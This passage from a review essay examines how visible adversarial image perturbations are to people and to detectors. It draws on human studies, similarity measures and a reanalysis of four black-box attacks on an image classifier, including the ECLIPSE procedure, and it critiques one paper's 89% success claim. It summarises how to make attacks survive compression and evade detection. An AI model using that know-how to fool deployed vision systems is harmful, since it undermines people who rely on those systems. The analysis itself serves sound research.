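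These budgets are large. On a 32 by 32 colour image, an L2 distance of 6 is a typical change of about 28 grey levels, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 allows changes of up to about 25. The studies therefore show that pixel distance is a poor measure in principle, but not that a change of 8 levels can alter what people think a picture contains. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller limits might prevent this. Participants were also asked only what the images showed, and someone who still recognises a horse may have noticed that the picture looks odd.

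SSIM can also misjudge similarity. Sharif and colleagues found a score of only 0.36 between a picture of a horse and a slightly transformed copy, but 0.89 between pictures of two different animals. One of those animal pictures scored 0.77 against a noisy copy of itself, so by SSIM it was closer to the picture of the other animal than to its own noisy copy.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares how a neural network responds to the original and perturbed images. According to *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), LPIPS agrees with human perception better than traditional measures do, but no such measure always matches human perception. Because LPIPS relies on a neural network, an attacker could in principle mislead it along with the classifier. These measures are useful for spotting poor candidates and for comparing perturbations of one kind, but a claim that people can't see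 a change has to be tested with people.

### Asking viewers

The question viewers are asked has a large effect on the result. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants each saw 40 images from four attacks, all with a budget of 16 grey levels, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two, so the attacks differed in visibility despite having the same budget.

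But these figures are rankings rather than detection rates. The participants believed that half of the 40 images were clean, but all of them were perturbed. Because participants had to choose exactly half, the average was bound to be 50%, however visible the changes were.

A separate test in the same paper mixed 25 perturbed images with 25 clean ones. Participants identified 42% of the perturbed images at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8. These figures are meaningful only when compared with the share of clean images that people also call perturbed, since a suspicious viewer will flag many of both. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers were asked to identify perturbed photographs of faces. They were right 60.8% of the time at a budget of 8/255 and did no better than guessing at 4/255.

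*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack as imperceptible if people's average rating of how modified its images look is within a set tolerance of their average rating of unaltered images from the same collection. This comparison accounts for old, badly lit photographs, which can look suspicious without any attack.

A study with 346 participants tested six attacks that have no pixel budget, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models. The changes were perceptible in all six. Using a diffusion model trained on photographs was therefore not enough to make the changes go unnoticed, at least in these three attacks.

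### Influence without notice

A perturbation can affect people's choices even when they don't know what it is doing. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested this in a series of experiments described in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In the first, people briefly saw images with strong perturbations, with a budget of 32 grey levels, and chose between the true class and the attacker's class. They made more errors than with control images, which had the same perturbation added upside down. But a change that strong might simply have covered up important parts of the image.

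The later experiments used budgets of 2 to 16 grey levels and let people take as long as they liked. In one of them, participants saw two copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette. One copy was perturbed to push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials participants chose the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the copy that looked more like a truck.

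At a budget of 2 grey levels, people chose the copy that matched the question on 52% of trials, slightly more often than chance. A neural network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%. People's answers about the same pair changed with the question, so they can't simply have been choosing the more distorted copy. About 390 people took part, enough to make a difference of two percentage points statistically reliable. The effect on people grew with the budget.

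Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. Veerabadran and colleagues found that participants still made few errors when labelling single images, even with perturbations of 16 grey levels. The experiments therefore show a weak bias in forced choices, a much smaller effect than the complete change of label that perturbations can cause in a network.

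The last experiment is the most relevant to natural-looking perturbations. Participants compared images perturbed using a transformer with images perturbed using a convolutional network, both at 16 grey levels, and more often chose the transformer's image as closer to the target class. The transformer's perturbations contained more edges and tended to follow the edges of the photograph. Across image pairs, people's preference correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edge strength. A perturbation with some of the structure of a photograph may therefore blend in better than shapeless noise and still influence people more.

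An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found only weak agreement between people and networks. Agreement varied widely between participants and images, and dropped to near chance once the experimenters controlled for details such as the choice of images and the answers on offer. Veerabadran and colleagues used subtler perturbations and stricter controls than the work this study had criticised, but the effect they found is also small.

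### Four attacks, three tests

Most of the experiments so far measured only one of survival, detection and visibility. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, measured all three for four query attacks. Each attack altered cat photographs from the Animals-10 dataset to make a ResNet152V2 classifier label them "dog". The attacker could see the classifier's confidence scores.

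*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced two of the attacks, SimBA and SimBA-DCT. SimBA changes one colour value at a time by a fixed step and keeps the change if it moves the model's scores toward the attacker's goal. SimBA-DCT does the same with low-frequency DCT patterns that cover the whole image. Square Attack makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help the attack.

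ECLIPSE, which Panebianco and colleagues designed, estimates slopes and then smooths them:

1. A substitute network that the attacker controls marks the parts of the photograph that matter most to its own answer.
2. The attack picks colour values at random within those parts, changes each slightly and records how the confidence in "dog" responds.
3. A Gaussian blur spreads each estimated slope over a square of 3 by 3 pixels.
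4. The attack moves the image along the blurred slopes, within the budget, and keeps the result if the confidence in "dog" rises.
5. It repeats these steps until the confidence passes 50%.

Each machine test used 150 perturbed images per attack and an L-infinity budget of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. To test survival, Panebianco and colleagues compressed the images as JPEGs at an unreported quality setting. They counted an image as surviving if its confidence score for "dog" fell by less than 0.05. To test detection, they trained a separate classifier for each attack to distinguish that attack's images from clean ones by their DCT spectra.

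For visibility, 127 people rated single images, some of them unaltered, from 0 ("not altered") to 3 ("very much visible"). The last column of the table gives the share of ratings that were 0 or 1, meaning that the viewer saw no change or only a slight one:

| Attack | Survived JPEG | Detector AUROC | Rated invisible or slight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.67% | 0.50 | 62.55% |
| SimBA | 2.00% | 0.63 | 27.23% |
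| SimBA-DCT | 1.33% | 0.73 | 82.34% |
| Square Attack | 15.33% | 0.96 | 8.94% |

ECLIPSE has the best overall record. Its lead over Square Attack in survival is only five images, 28 compared with 23, which could easily be chance. But the detector trained on Square Attack's images recognised them almost perfectly, while the one trained on ECLIPSE's did no better than guessing. Panebianco and colleagues report 87% accuracy for the ECLIPSE detector, but this reflects the large number of clean images in the test, since the detector caught only about 1% of the perturbed ones.

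SimBA-DCT shows that smooth perturbations can be detected. Its changes fill a square in the low-frequency corner of the spectrum, and the detector trained on its images used this pattern to detect 47% of them with no false alarms. The spectral model in the previous section assumed random changes with no such regular outline when it suggested that smooth perturbations leave little evidence. The detectors were simple and trained on few examples, so a better one might also detect ECLIPSE. No attack in the study was designed to evade the detector.

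The survey participants came mainly from student mailing lists and social media, and most were probably under 30. People who had not heard of adversarial examples gave higher ratings to everything, including the unaltered images, but both groups ranked the attacks in the same order. More than half the participants rated the perturbations from SimBA and Square Attack "very much visible". The ratings for SimBA-DCT were very close to those for unaltered photographs.

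### Why the least visible perturbations survived worst

Only two of SimBA-DCT's 150 images survived, even though its changes are smooth and should pass through JPEG well. Three survived for SimBA, whose changes are isolated specks, so SimBA-DCT gained nothing from being smooth.

SimBA-DCT's low visibility is easier to explain. In the original design, a step of 0.1 adds 0.1 to one DCT coefficient, which changes each pixel value in a 224-pixel image by at most about a quarter of a grey level. The same step in SimBA changes one colour value of one pixel by about 25 grey levels. After 1,000 successful steps, both perturbations have an L2 size of about 3.2, but SimBA has left 1,000 strong specks, while SimBA-DCT has typically changed each value by about 2 levels. All four attacks had the same L-infinity limit, but SimBA-DCT probably stayed well below it.

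A small margin may be one reason so few of its perturbations survived. An attack that moves in tiny steps and stops as soon as it succeeds gives "dog" almost no lead. ECLIPSE takes much larger steps, changing the most affected pixel by at least 5 grey levels each time, so its last step can carry the image well past 50%.

Panebianco and colleagues' measure of survival also favours attacks that end with a large lead. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are the only classes with any real probability. If an image has a 50% probability of "dog", that drops to 45% when the raw lead of "dog" falls by 0.2. If it starts at 99.9%, the lead has to fall by about 4 before the probability drops by the same five points. If the attacks ended with different leads, the survival figures partly measure that difference.

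Luo and colleagues provide some independent support. Their attack tries to maximise the gap between the probability of the target class and that of the next most likely class, within a limit on their measure of visibility. On CIFAR-10, 76% of its images kept the target label after JPEG compression, compared with 52.3% for an iterative version of the fast method at the same limit. The larger gap probably explains part of this difference. But their attack also chose textured pixels and optimised the same visibility measure that set the limit for both attacks, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the gap.

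A small margin can't fully explain why SimBA-DCT failed under compression. Its images lost a median of 0.5 in confidence. If they started just above 50%, "dog" must have ended close to zero, and a fall from 50% to 1% takes a change of about 4.6 in the raw lead. Compression therefore removed much of the perturbation's effect, or altered the photograph in ways that pushed the answer back towards "cat". A perturbation that changes each value by only a few grey levels could be vulnerable to both. To test the small-margin hypothesis, experimenters could run all four attacks until "dog" leads by the same amount, then compress the images. If SimBA-DCT still failed, its failure would need another explanation.

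### What blurring changed

Panebianco and colleagues also ran ECLIPSE without its blur and without its substitute network:

| Version | Survived JPEG | Median loss of confidence | Detector AUROC | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.67% | 0.15 | 0.50 | 8,125 |
| Without blur | 0.67% | 0.36 | 0.68 | 12,870 |
| Without substitute network | 16.00% | 0.17 | 0.71 | 9,880 |

The blur raised the number of surviving images from 1 to 28. One sentence in the paper credits the improvement to removing the blur, but the paper's figures clearly contradict this. The substitute network made little difference to survival, though it reduced the number of queries and made the images harder to detect.

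Blurring also made the changes easier to see, according to more than half of the participants who compared images made with and without it. Contrast sensitivity may explain this, since people see the finest patterns poorly and a blur moves energy from them towards coarser ones. Blurring also spreads each change over neighbouring pixels, so it may have made the perturbation larger in L2 as well as smoother. Comparing perturbations of equal L2 size would show how much of the gain in survival and the extra visibility comes from their shape alone.

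### The 89% claim

Panebianco and colleagues conclude that ECLIPSE achieved "adversarial success in 89% of cases" after JPEG compression, compared with 27% for Square Attack. These figures come from a different column of their results, which gives the share of images for which confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.3 (89.33% for ECLIPSE and 26.67% for Square Attack).

An attack can fail even when the loss is less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops once "dog" passes 50%. If an image stops at 52% and loses 0.15, the median for ECLIPSE, "dog" is left with 37% and "cat" may have as much as 63%, in which case the classifier is right again. The image still counts towards the 89%. By the paper's own measure, 18.67% of images survive. That measure is strict, so the share that the classifier still called "dog" could be higher, but the paper doesn't report it.

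### Three results for the same image

The three tests used different images. The survey images had a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, while those in the compression and detection tests had a budget of 0.1. The perturbations that survived JPEG may therefore have been more visible than the ratings indicate, and the ones people rated might survive less often. All the results also come from one classifier and one change of label, from "cat" to "dog", so the attacks could rank differently with other classifiers or labels.

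Even with matching budgets, separate averages would not show how often an attack survives compression, evades detection and looks natural all at once. If 18.67% of ECLIPSE's images survive and 62.55% look unaltered or only slightly altered, the share that does both could be anywhere from zero to 18.67%. It may well be near the low end, because a stronger perturbation is more likely both to survive and to be seen. A joint test would compress each image, run the detector on it and show it to viewers, then report the share that passes all three. It would also include clean images compressed the same way, so that the detector and viewers don't mistake JPEG artifacts for an attack.
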